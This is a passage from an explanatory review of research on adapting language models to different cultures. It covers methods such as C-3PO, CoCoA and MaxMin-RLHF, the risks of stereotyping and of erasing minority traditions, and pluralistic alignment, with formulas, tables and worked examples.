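A model that changes its answer wherever it has a strong idea of how a country differs may be relying on a stereotype. Comparing the results with a real survey offers some protection, since a very inaccurate stereotype would lower the score, but it doesn't protect people who disagree with their country's most common answer. The experiments were also entirely in English, so they don't show whether the trained model would adapt to a stated country equally well in Amharic.

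### Global and local harms

CARE and CultureSPA both treat cultural difference as something to learn, but neither specifies what should stay the same across cultures. Researchers at the Canadian company Cohere tried to do so for safety in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024). They had native speakers write harmful requests in their own languages and label each one as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognize, or a local harm, which people would need to know the culture or its history to recognize. For example, bomb-making instructions are a global harm, while a nickname that sounds innocent to outsiders but insults an ethnic group is a local one.

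The labels let the researchers check whether safety training works on both kinds. They reported fewer harmful answers across six languages, with little loss of general ability. The distinction still helps, because a model should refuse the bomb request everywhere but needs local knowledge to handle the nickname. It helps less with the parent's question. Many people in one country would label approval of a gay son as the harm, while many in another would label disapproval, so the annotators' labels would reproduce the dispute.

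### Training toward the answer most languages give

The methods so far try to improve adaptation. C-3PO, short for "cross-lingual cultural consistent preference optimisation", addresses the other part of the problem, which is the model's tendency to guess a culture from the language. Resck and colleagues developed it so that a model told its user is British would keep giving British answers when the conversation moves into Spanish.

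It works as follows:

1. Take an everyday question from BLEnD, such as which sport is most popular, and remove any mention of a country. Ask it in eight languages with the same four answer options.
2. Find the answer that more languages give than any other.
3. Make a preference pair for each language, with that answer as the preferred one. If the model gave a different answer in the language, reject that answer. If it already agreed, reject one of the other options at random.
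4. Leave out some of the questions, so that corrections fall more evenly across the languages.
5. Train the model with direct preference optimization, on batches that contain the same question in all eight languages.

Suppose the model answers "soccer" in Spanish, Arabic, Greek, Indonesian and Persian, "baseball" in English and Korean, and "table tennis" in Chinese. Soccer wins with five of the eight votes. The model then learns to prefer soccer to baseball when asked in English or Korean, and soccer to table tennis when asked in Chinese.

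The training questions don't state an identity, even though the training is meant to make models respect a stated one. The training weakens the influence of the language, but the prompt still has to supply the identity.

#### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who toss coins will agree half the time, so raw agreement overstates how consistent a model is. Chance-corrected agreement subtracts what luck would produce:

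$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a model's answers in two languages agree 80 percent of the time and chance would give 50 percent, then $\kappa = (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$, which means the model achieves 60 percent of the possible improvement over chance. The correction also matters when a model picks option A nine times in ten regardless of the question. Its answers agree about 82 percent of the time, but random answers with the same bias would too, so $\kappa$ is about zero.

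For more than two languages, Resck and colleagues start from a standard version called Fleiss's $\kappa$, which counts agreeing pairs. With $N$ questions and $n$ languages,

$$P_o = \frac{1}{Nn(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1), \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of languages that give answer $j$ to question $i$, and $p_j$ is the share of all answers that are $j$. In the sports example, the five votes for soccer contribute $5 \times 4 = 20$ and the two for baseball contribute $2 \times 1 = 2$. That makes 22 of a possible $8 \times 7 = 56$, or 0.39.

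Their own variant, $\kappa_S$, counts every invalid response as a new answer that matches no other. Suppose the model had produced gibberish in Chinese instead of "table tennis". Under $\kappa_S$, the agreement would stay at 0.39. Dropping Chinese would raise it to 22 of 42, or 0.52, so the failure would make the model look more consistent.

On questions that name no country, C-3PO raised $\kappa_S$ from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen 2.5 3B, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B. The models also became more consistent when they wrote their own answers, though across all eight languages only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant. Combining C-3PO with a nationality in the prompt gave better results than the nationality alone.

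Resck and colleagues also looked at where in a model the prompt language affects the answer. In Llama, which has 32 layers, answers typical of the country associated with the prompt language became much more common in the later layers, just as the answer was settling. They don't know whether C-3PO changes the representations behind this tendency or only the behavior that depends on them.

#### Can the majority outvote the language that knows?

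In South Korea, baseball draws bigger crowds than soccer. If a model answers "baseball" in Korean and "soccer" in five other languages, the Korean answer may draw on something the model learned from Korean text, but C-3PO treats it as a mistake because it is outvoted. Each language gets one vote on every question, even when the model can answer well in only one of them. Qi and colleagues also found that the majority answer is often wrong.

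In one of three checks, Resck and colleagues tested whether the trained models had started to favor some country's answers. The consensus answers leaned toward the United States, whose share was up to 4.1 points higher than in the original models' answers. This lean mostly did not carry over to the trained models' answers, in which no country's share had moved by more than 1.2 points.

The other checks tested whether the models still answered BLEnD questions correctly when the country was named, and whether they still gave the answer that fits an assigned nationality. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training.

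| Model | Knowledge of the eight training countries | Knowledge of other countries | Answer fits the assigned nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 62.7 → 62.4 | 59.5 → 59.8 | 42.4 → 43.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.7 → 71.1 | 65.7 → 63.3 | 58.4 → 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 → 62.0 | 62.2 → 56.7 | 49.9 → 43.1 |
| Llama, softer vote | 69.8 → 67.9 | 62.2 → 60.3 | 49.9 → 48.2 |

Qwen lost almost nothing and Gemma lost a little, but Llama's losses are serious, especially in following a stated nationality, which C-3PO is meant to protect. The softer vote reduced these losses. It gives more weight to languages in which the model is confident, uses the model's second choice as the rejected answer, and skips questions where the vote is close. Nobody has tested which of these changes helped. Weighting by confidence at least partly answers the objection, because a confident answer in Korean can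 then count for more than a guess in Greek.

The checks are inconclusive. The knowledge test appears to use BLEnD's original multiple-choice questions, which are in English, so it would miss a loss that shows up only when someone asks in Korean. A more direct check would be to take the questions that the model originally got right in one language and wrong in most others, and count how many it still gets right in that language.

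Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only where a stated identity determines which culture's answer to give, and say that adapting to the language is often appropriate otherwise. Their trained models can't make that distinction, because the training also made them more consistent when the prompt stated no identity. C-3PO trains a small add-on and leaves the model's main weights unchanged, so a developer could work around this by enabling the add-on only for users who have said where they are from.

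### Adapting only when there is a cue

*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds that distinction into the training. It starts from the observation that methods against social bias usually aim for equal treatment everywhere. That is reasonable for stereotypes about nurses and engineers, but it goes wrong for culture, because a preference for Korean drinks is a bias in one sentence and the right answer in another.

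The training examples are sentences with a blank, and for each one the model compares the same two candidates, *sikhye* (a sweet Korean rice drink) and espresso. Training pushes the model to favor *sikhye* in "A representative Korean dessert drink", which contains a cultural cue, and to favor neither in "Alone at home, drinking", which contains none. Because the candidates are the same in both sentences, the model can't succeed by always favoring *sikhye* and has to use the cue.

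The score of a candidate $e$ in a context $c$ is

$$s(e \mid c) = \log P(e \mid c) - \alpha \log P_0(e),$$

where $P_0(e)$ is how likely the original model was to produce the word with no context. Subtracting it stops common words from winning just because they are common. With $\Delta(c)$ for the local candidate's score minus the other's, and leaving out scaling constants, the two main training losses are

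$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cue}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta(c_{\text{cue}})), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{neutral}} = \Delta(c_{\text{neutral}})^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the local candidate pulls ahead, and the second is smallest when the two candidates are level. A third term penalizes departures from the model's original behavior in neutral sentences.

Lee and colleagues trained and tested four models in ten languages, including Korean, Hindi and Arabic. Their bias score is the percentage of comparisons in which the Western candidate beats the local one. It should be near 0 with a cue and near 50 without one. On average, CoCoA cut the score with a cue from 43 to 24, and the score without a cue ended at 50.2. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 0.4 points.

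In Korean, a method designed to remove social bias taught Llama to prefer Korean items with or without a cue. The score, which falls as the preference for local items grows, dropped from 47.0 to 20.8 with a cue and from 49.4 to 21.8 without a cue, the neutral condition. CoCoA scored 3.6 with a cue and 51.3 without one. It needed both of its training losses. Without the neutral loss, the neutral score fell to 37.0 across the ten languages, and without the other loss, the models stopped favoring local items after a cue.

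CoCoA comes closest to teaching a model to respond to context and not just to language, because its neutral sentences are also in the local language. A Korean sentence with no other cue should not make the model favor Korean items, so the training teaches it that the language alone is not enough reason to favor them.

The averages somewhat overstate the improvement. The neutral score of 50.2 combines results such as 58.6 for Mistral in Korean and 36.0 for Llama in Vietnamese, and Gemma 3 12B improved much less than the other models. The scoring also measures how much the context raises a word's probability, not whether the model would write that word. Suppose a Korean cue raises the probability of "espresso" from 0.1 to 0.2 percent and that of *sikhye* from 0.001 to 0.05 percent. *Sikhye* scores higher because its probability rose fiftyfold, but the model would still write "espresso" four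 times as often.

Lee and colleagues treat a cultural cue as either present or absent, which suits an explicit phrase like "Korean dessert drink" better than a passing mention of Ramadan. They tested only fill-in-the-blank tasks, with Western items as the only alternative. A neutral preference also isn't enough to make an answer useful. A model that finds 112 and 911 equally likely doesn't help someone who needs an emergency number unless it also learns to list both or ask where they are.

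Extending CoCoA from drinks to moral stances would be a mistake. If the parent of a gay son wrote that the family lived in Lagos, a model trained with CoCoA would favor whatever view of homosexuality it associated with Nigeria. The location should change the legal warnings in the reply but not its support for the son, and CoCoA cannot separate the two.

### Building culture into the network

The most extensive change is to add new parts to the model. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) separates the request in a text from explicit cultural concepts, such as idioms and titles, and implicit signals, such as tone and formality. Specialized modules process the cultural part, and the system revises answers that don't fit the identity it has inferred. Shen and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several cultural tests.

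But tone and formality are partly properties of the language, so this approach may strengthen the guessing that C-3PO tries to remove. Their opening example shows the risk: an assistant makes a user from Varanasi, a Hindu holy city, uncomfortable by recommending beef. The better assistant infers from the city that it should suggest something else, which is sensible for most people there but presumptuous toward the city's large Muslim minority. It could have asked in one line what the user eats.

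### The methods compared

The studies used different models and tests, so effect sizes can't be compared across rows. Most of the evidence on training comes from small open models. CultureSPA measures survey answers, C-3PO measures everyday knowledge, and CoCoA measures word choice. None of these tasks closely resembles giving advice to a parent.

| Method | Cue used | Data needed | Effect on consistency across languages | Effect on adaptation |
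|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompting | A country named in the prompt | None | Uncertain; the prompt language can still sway the answer | Better match for 71–81% of countries with GPT-4 models, worse for some |
| CARE | The topic of the question and, in practice, its language | 3,490 questions and 31,700 responses scored by native speakers | Untested; may tie answers more closely to language | Gains of up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale |
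| CultureSPA | A country named in the prompt | 260 survey questions; the model generates the rest | Untested, because all experiments were in English | 1.1 points out of 100 beyond prompting for Llama 3, 3.9 for Mistral |
| Multilingual Alignment Prism | Native speakers' labels for global and local harms | Harmful requests written in each language | Aims for the same protection from global harms everywhere | Aims to cover harms that only locals would recognize |
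| C-3PO | None in training; a stated nationality in use | 275 everyday questions in eight languages, with no human preference labels | $\kappa_S$ rises by 0.07–0.10 | Little change for Qwen, a small loss for Gemma and a larger one for Llama |
| CoCoA | A cultural cue in the sentence | Sentences with and without cues, labeled by native speakers, and matched pairs of items | No direct test, but it discourages guessing from language | Preference for Western items after a local cue falls from 43 to 24 |

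## Can adapting to a culture suppress its minority traditions?

Adapting to a culture can suppress its minority traditions, the ways of living or judging that smaller or less powerful groups follow within a country, language or religion. This happens because most methods treat a country or a language as if it had one answer to each question. CultureSPA, for example, scored a model by how well it matched each country's most common answers. A model that learns more faithfully what most people in a country think may also be more confident when it gives these groups the wrong answer.

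### Omission and simplification

*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes erasure by omission, where a culture is left out altogether, from erasure by simplification, where it is included but reduced to a one-dimensional picture.

To measure omission, researchers asked a model which city to visit, each time mentioning an interest such as art or spirituality. None of the 280 replies named a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa. Even within popular regions, the replies showed little variety. London was the only Northern European city named, and Paris made up 94 percent of the mentions of Western Europe.

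To measure simplification, the study collected 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and had people mark the themes. The model wrote about the economy more often for African cities than for cities on any other continent. It wrote about culture less often for African cities than for those in Europe, North America or Latin America. Eight of the ten cities it most often described in terms of art, museums and architecture were in the West. In the travel replies, Southern Asia appeared mostly when the user was interested in spirituality.

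Both kinds of erasure can also happen within a country, when a model ignores a small community or mentions it only for one picturesque ritual. But not every omission is a harm. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that a claim of erasure needs a stated alternative and a social or historical pattern that the output would help to continue. For example, a one-sentence answer about breakfast in India has to leave out nearly everything. Anyone who calls that erasure should be able to say what a better sentence would include and which harmful pattern the omission would help to continue.

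### Little text from small groups

Models learn about a tradition mainly from what people have written about it, and some communities have written very little. *Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) studied what anthropologists call "little traditions", the local customs of ordinary people rather than the codified "great traditions" of elites. In India, people pass on little traditions mostly through stories, songs and practice. Where a government restricts what people may publish, models may have even less to learn from.

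Chhikara and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios after discussions with sociologists and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o. The best models explained only five correctly. In one scenario, a mechanic in a village in Uttar Pradesh wants to marry a woman from the same village and caste without upsetting anyone. All five models approved. Their answers reflected the widely documented rules about caste and clan but missed the local custom of marrying outside the village, so following their advice could have led the mechanic into a serious conflict.

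Lack of knowledge explains only part of such failures. When the researchers told the models which tradition or region to bear in mind, Llama 3.3 explained ten of the 12 scenarios correctly. The hints nearly gave the answers away, and 12 scenarios is a small test. But a larger study, *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that models know more than they use. In that study, 108 people from 71 regions of India checked 540 stories that six models had set in those regions. They found misrepresentations in 88 percent of the stories, though that figure also counts spelling mistakes and lapses of logic. Yet when the researchers turned the errors into plain questions, the models answered 77 percent correctly in English and 60 percent in Indian languages.

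#### Whose customs count as Indian?

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested which part of India models treat as typical. They asked five people from each of five regions 611 questions about everyday life, and accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five people agreed on it. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, but they shared the same answer on only 52 of those (39.4 percent). For example, discounts are most common at Diwali in the north and at Durga Puja in the east.

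Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then answered 79 multiple-choice questions about India that named no region. Each option came from one or more of the regions. A model with no regional preference would have chosen each region's answer about 20 percent of the time.

| Region | How often the models chose its answer |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8% |
| North | 22.4–26.1% |
| South | 16.6–19.9% |
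| East | 13.3–18.9% |
| West | 12.9–17.7% |

Madhusudan and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the amount of text available in each language. Hindi, the main language of the north and center, has billions of tokens in Common Crawl, while Assamese, Odia and Kannada have 10 to 100 times fewer. Bollywood films also present the north to the rest of the world as if it were all of India.

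But scarce text doesn't explain all the results. When a question named a region, the models gave fully correct answers only 13 to 21 percent of the time, and that rate differed by just three to five points between regions. The models were only slightly more accurate about the center than about the east, yet their answers still presented the center's customs as India's. The north and center also agree with each other more than any other pair of regions, so a model that favored widely shared answers would show the same bias. The study can't separate these explanations, and five people recruited online are weak evidence for the customs of a region with tens or hundreds of millions of inhabitants.

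### An average that nobody holds

A group can be large and well documented and still disappear when researchers reduce a country to one number. Suppose a survey asks how acceptable it is for parents to choose their child's spouse, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In one country, 60 percent of people answer 9 and 40 percent answer 2. The average is

$$0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.2,$$

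which is a view that nobody in the country holds. A model trained to match it would give lukewarm approval that satisfies neither side. A model that always answered 9 would express a real opinion, but the 40 percent would vanish from its answers.

Common ways of scoring models reward that disappearance. One of them gives partial credit for being close, so that two answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ on a scale with $k$ options have a similarity of

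$$1 - \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{k-1}.$$

On the ten-point scale, 9 and 2 are seven steps apart and have a similarity of 0.22. The table shows how four models would score against the people in the example.

| What the model answers | Exact matches | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to everyone | 0% | 0.62 |
| 9 to everyone | 60% | 0.69 |
| 9 or 2 at random, in the right proportions (60/40) | 52% | 0.63 |
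| What each person would have said | 100% | 1.00 |

The model that reproduces the country's actual division scores worse than the one that ignores the minority and answers 9 to everyone, because it often gives people the other group's answer. To do better than "9 to everyone", a model needs some way of telling which group each person belongs to. If it has none, a developer who tunes it for this score will push it toward the majority's answer.

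A model can also suppress the minority answer without such tuning. Suppose it has learned from its training text to give 9 a 60 percent probability as the next word and 2 a 40 percent probability. If the developer sets it to always produce the most likely continuation, it will output 9 every time. Users will never see 2, even though the model still gives it a 40 percent probability.

#### Better scores and fewer answers

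In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured this loss during training, using the same similarity score. They fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, with 20 respondents per country. Then they asked the models to answer as particular people, described by details such as country, age, sex, class and education. The models' match with real respondents improved by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but their answers became far less varied.

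| | Before training | After training | Real respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers for people from different countries (out of 100) | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Number of different answers used per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |
| Share of answers that match the most common human one | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |

The researchers trained the models on individual people's answers, chosen for variety, rather than on national averages. The models still ended up giving nearly everyone the same answer. Gemma 2's match improved by about two points, but the difference between countries fell from 17.5 to 0.5.

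Fine-tuning can suppress the majority's answer as well as minority ones. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents chose "trust somewhat" and 26.9 percent chose "do not trust very much". Nearly all the fine-tuned models gave the second answer every time.

For one Nigerian persona, the match got worse after adaptation in every model family, falling from 51.5 to 37.6 in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues present this as a danger to underrepresented groups. The result shows that adaptation can leave someone worse off, but a single persona isn't enough to tell how often that happens. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning on models with at most nine billion parameters, so the drop might be smaller with preference training or a larger model.

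#### More agreement than the country has

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, measures how far a group shares one set of answers. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied it to ten countries and 12 topics from the World Values Survey. For each country, the researchers gave ten models six versions of a prompt, producing 60 artificial respondents to compare with the real ones.

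The method correlates every respondent's answers with everyone else's and finds the single pattern that accounts for the most agreement. The strength of the consensus is that pattern's share of the total,

$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r},$$

where the $\lambda$ values (eigenvalues of the table of correlations) measure how much each pattern accounts for, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. If $VE$ is higher for the models than for the people, the models agree with one another more than the country does.

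Pothugunta and Lalor averaged the results separately for five countries with more ethnic diversity, such as Malaysia and Peru, and five with less, such as Japan and Greece. The models' consensus was stronger than the people's in 18 of the 24 combinations of topic and group. On religious values, the models matched the people's consensus on 80 to 100 percent of the questions but exaggerated its strength by about 0.17. On science and technology, they matched it on fewer than half of the questions but still agreed with one another more than the people did. On happiness, the models agreed with one another less than the people did, especially for the less diverse countries.

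Some exaggeration is unsurprising, since the prompts asked for a country's answers rather than those of 60 different inhabitants. But the exaggeration matters to dissenters, because one who dislikes how a chatbot portrays their country and tries another will often get the same portrayal.

### Using a label for a person

A model has to identify a user's culture before adapting to it, and usually it has only a label, such as a language or a country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) estimated how much such labels leave out. It compared the default answers of ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

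Country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in how well a model matched a person. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, together explained about as much. Combining them with country raised the share to between 28 and 43 percent, leaving most of the variation unexplained. For most of the models, country mattered much less on questions about personal values than on questions about public issues.

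The models matched richer and better educated people more closely, and they matched Muslims least well of all the social groups. The gaps are modest. On a scale from 0 to 1, Muslims scored 0.035 below the average, while Sweden, the best-matched country, scored 0.09 above Bulgaria, the worst. But a developer who corrected only for country would give a Muslim in Sweden the same answers as other Swedes, though that user may differ from most of them on questions where religion matters.

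The study measured how well people fit the models' defaults, so it doesn't settle how strongly countries shape values. Wightman and colleagues describe a long dispute over that question. Some researchers find that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others argue that nations are powerful cultural units.

#### More labels, and a more detailed stereotype

The obvious improvement is to give the model more information about the user. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and seven models, including GPT-5.1. Each model answered 55 questions with no information about the person, and again with a profile of the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

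The profiles improved the match for five of the seven models. The average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own rose from 0.58 to 0.61 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.34 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the models had moved closer to the individual or to the typical member of a group. For each group of people who share a characteristic, such as an age range, they found the middle of the group's answers. They counted how often the model's answers for a person were closer to that middle than the person's own answers were. Answers from another random member of the group would be closer about 50 percent of the time. For the five models that the profiles had helped, the rate was between 55 and 83 percent, with GPT-5.1 at 81. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, the results for the real groups differed clearly from those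 for the shuffled ones, so the models were following the demographic labels.

The comparison with 50 percent is harsher than it looks. When a model knows only a few labels about a person, its best guess is close to the middle of the group, and an ideal guesser would score far above 50 percent. The result therefore reflects the limits of labels more than bad reasoning. For example, a profile of a woman as 24, middle class and from Asia doesn't show whether she wants to marry the man her parents have found.

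Replacing the profile with an artificial conversation, in which the person asked for career or investment advice, made the answers less typical of the group. The average for the seven models fell from 66 to 44 percent, and for GPT-5.1 from 81 to 32 percent. Three of four models also moved away from the group's middle in a test with 80 real conversations. But less typical answers aren't necessarily more accurate. After the artificial conversations, GPT-5.1 matched people slightly worse than when it knew nothing about them, perhaps because people reveal little about their religion or family when they ask about investments.

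#### Subgroups in Singapore

A developer could instead train a model on the views of smaller groups. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for Singapore in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, with 2,012 respondents and 98 subgroups based on sex, age, ethnicity, religion and pairs of these. The models predicted each subgroup's most common answer to 214 questions. GPT-4.1, without special training, was right 57.4 percent of the time.

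Tan and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on 50 of the subgroups and tested them on the other 48, which combined characteristics in new ways. For example, a model that had learned about Indians and Hindus separately might have to answer as an Indian Hindu. Average accuracy rose by 17.4 points, from 45 to about 62 percent.

Whether the training was fair depends on the measure. The relative gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served subgroups narrowed from 24 to 18 percent, but the relative gap in the size of the errors widened from 28 to about 34 percent. Of the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 gained the least, and the answers for them had been among the least accurate at the start.

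The gap widened only in relative terms, and training reduced the error for all 13 subgroups. Averaged across the models, the worst-served subgroup had an error of 0.313 before training and 0.215 after, while the best-served had 0.232 before and 0.145 after. The worst group's error was therefore 35 percent larger than the best group's before training and 48 percent larger afterwards, but the absolute difference fell from 0.081 to 0.070.

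Dividing a country into subgroups also repeats the 60/40 problem on a smaller scale. If 60 percent of Malay Muslims give one answer, the training treats it as the answer for every Malay Muslim. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may silence minorities within the subgroups. They also left out any subgroup with fewer than 30 respondents to a question, so the smallest communities had no target.

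### Is a local majority still better than a foreign default?

A supporter of cultural adaptation can reply that some generalization is unavoidable, because a model never has complete information about a user. A model that avoids generalizing about Nigerians still makes assumptions about a Nigerian user, usually based on Americans. An assumption that fits 60 percent of the people in a country seems better than a foreign one that fits fewer.

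On average, the evidence supports this reply. Profiles brought five of Zhong and colleagues' seven models closer to individual people's answers, though GPT-5.1 improved only slightly. Cultural prompting also improved the GPT-4 models' match for most countries. In Singapore, accuracy rose by at least 15 points for all 21 subgroups with detailed results, including Malays and Indians, so the majority could be served better without serving minorities worse.

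However, the Singapore models were trained on each subgroup's answers and told which subgroup to represent. This is much more careful than training on a national majority's answers, so its success doesn't show that the cruder method would also succeed. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing that method, and found higher average scores along with the collapse in variety and the Nigerian persona's loss. None of these studies followed members of a minority to compare how well a foreign default, the national majority's answer and their own group's answer would serve them.

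The effect probably depends on the minority. In the marriage example, suppose the foreign default is 2, meaning that parents should almost never choose a spouse. That answer suits the 40 percent, who would lose it if the model switched to 9. A gay teenager in a conservative country is in the same position, since today's models lean liberal on homosexuality. The switch may bring little or no improvement for a community, such as the mechanic's village, that differs from both the foreign default and the national majority.

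The harm from being wrong also varies. A user in eastern India who reads that discounts are most common at Diwali may miss a few bargains. A woman who reads that daughters in her country accept their parents' choice of husband may conclude that she has no say, even if two in five of her neighbors would support her in refusing.

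## What could protect minority traditions?

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI models serve people with differing values rather than one average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three forms of it. A model can present the range of reasonable views, adopt a view that someone chooses, or reproduce the spread of views in a population.

### One question and three kinds of answer

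Suppose 90 percent of people in a country see nothing wrong with marrying someone of another religion. The other 10 percent belong to a religious minority that expects its members to marry within the faith. A young woman from this minority asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to marry a man outside the faith.

#### Presenting the range of views

Sorensen and colleagues call a model "Overton pluralistic" if its answers cover every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Such a model would give the woman both the common view and her community's, as long as her community's counts as reasonable.

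Whether a minority view is included depends on how "reasonable" is defined. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths" of the population agree with it, and they suggest setting a minimum level of support. A minimum of 5 percent could include a minority view that a minimum of 15 percent would exclude. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) defines reasonable answers as those that a majority would agree on. Taken literally, this excludes every minority view, and the model would present only one side of most disputes. A very low minimum would instead create false balance, because a few percent of people will agree with almost anything. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but they add that models struggle to do this.

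The result also depends on whose views the model covers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, asks researchers to say whether they mean the views of everyone, one country or one subgroup, and it suggests the range of views *within* a group as a topic for new work. For the woman, that range might include the views of clergy who bless mixed marriages and of families who came to accept them. She probably needs to hear these more than the views of the other 90 percent.

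#### Steering to a chosen view

A "steerable" model answers from a perspective someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. If the woman asks for her faith's view, she gets it in full, however small the faith is. This protects a tradition better than the other two forms if the model knows the tradition, but models often know little about small ones. Steerability also does nothing for a member who doesn't ask. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broadly defined perspective can hide differences among the people it represents. For example, a reply "from a Hindu perspective" will probably follow the best-documented kind of Hinduism.

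#### Matching the population

A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as the population does:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{population}}(y \mid x).$$

It would suit a simulated survey but not advice, because it would tell nine out of ten people that mixed marriages are fine and tell the tenth to marry within the faith, regardless of who was asking. The woman would have a one-in-ten chance of reading her own community's view, and someone outside it would have the same chance of being told to obey a religion they don't follow.

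### The average and the worst-off group

Most post-training aims to please annotators on average. The table compares two policies (ways for a model to answer) using invented satisfaction scores from 0 to 1.

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.6 |

A developer who maximizes the average will choose A unless the minority makes up more than about 29 percent of the population. One who maximizes the result for the worst-off group will choose B, however small the minority is.

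*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns the second rule into a training method. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers annotators prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model blends the preferences of different groups in proportion to their size. If 90% of annotators belong to a majority that prefers one answer with a probability of 0.9, and the rest prefer it with a probability of 0.1, the reward model learns 0.82, which is much closer to the majority's preference than to the minority's.

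Chakraborty and colleagues proved a lower bound on this error that rises as a group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They also found that when one group of annotators outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted the majority's choices 71.6 percent of the time and the minority's 42 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

Their method works as follows:

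1. Decide how many groups there are and set up a reward model for each.
2. Assign every annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
4. Train the chatbot in small updates. Before each one, find the group with the lowest reward and adjust the chatbot in that group's favor.

The chatbot $\pi$ therefore maximizes

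$$\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, and the last term penalizes the chatbot for drifting away from the original model $\rho$.

In three tests with a seven-billion-parameter model, MaxMin-RLHF produced answers that beat the original model's 56 to 60 percent of the time when judged by the minority's preferences. Using a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one data, the figure was only 45 to 46 percent. The majority lost nothing by this comparison. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from groups of equal size, and a single reward model trained on equal groups already reached 52 to 54 percent for the second group. GPT-4 also both simulated the annotators and judged the results.

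In a smaller test, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. These preferences were easy to reconcile, because a review can be both positive and short. Opposing views on a mixed marriage can't be combined this way, because a reply can't both approve and disapprove of it.

#### Very small groups

MaxMin-RLHF works least well for the smallest minorities, which most need it. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority needed a share of about 20 percent to come near parity with the majority. The method learns each group's preferences only from that group's annotators, so the reward model for a small group is unreliable, and the chatbot is trained to satisfy a poor estimate of what that group prefers.

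Mukherjee and colleagues propose using everyone's data to learn which traits people care about, and each group's data only to learn how much weight that group gives them. In symbols, the preferences of group $u$ are $\theta_u = B w_u$, where $B$ is the large table of shared traits and $w_u$ is the group's short list of weights. This improved the win rate over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20 percent. It should help most with preferences that people share, such as a liking for clear answers. A belief that only the minority holds still has to be learned from the minority's few annotators.

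#### The power of the smallest group

Serving the worst-off group first can also give a tiny group great influence. The example could include an extreme sect, making up one person in a thousand, that wants the chatbot to condemn every mixed marriage. The sect rates policy B at 0.05 and a third policy, C, at 0.2, while everyone else rates C at 0.3. The rule would now select C. The majority's rating of the selected policy would fall from 0.7 to 0.3 and the religious minority's from 0.6 to 0.3, while the sect's would rise by 0.15.

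A developer could ignore groups below a certain size, but the smallest traditions would then lose protection. Ignoring unreasonable demands instead would require someone to decide what is reasonable, the same difficulty that arises with the range of views.

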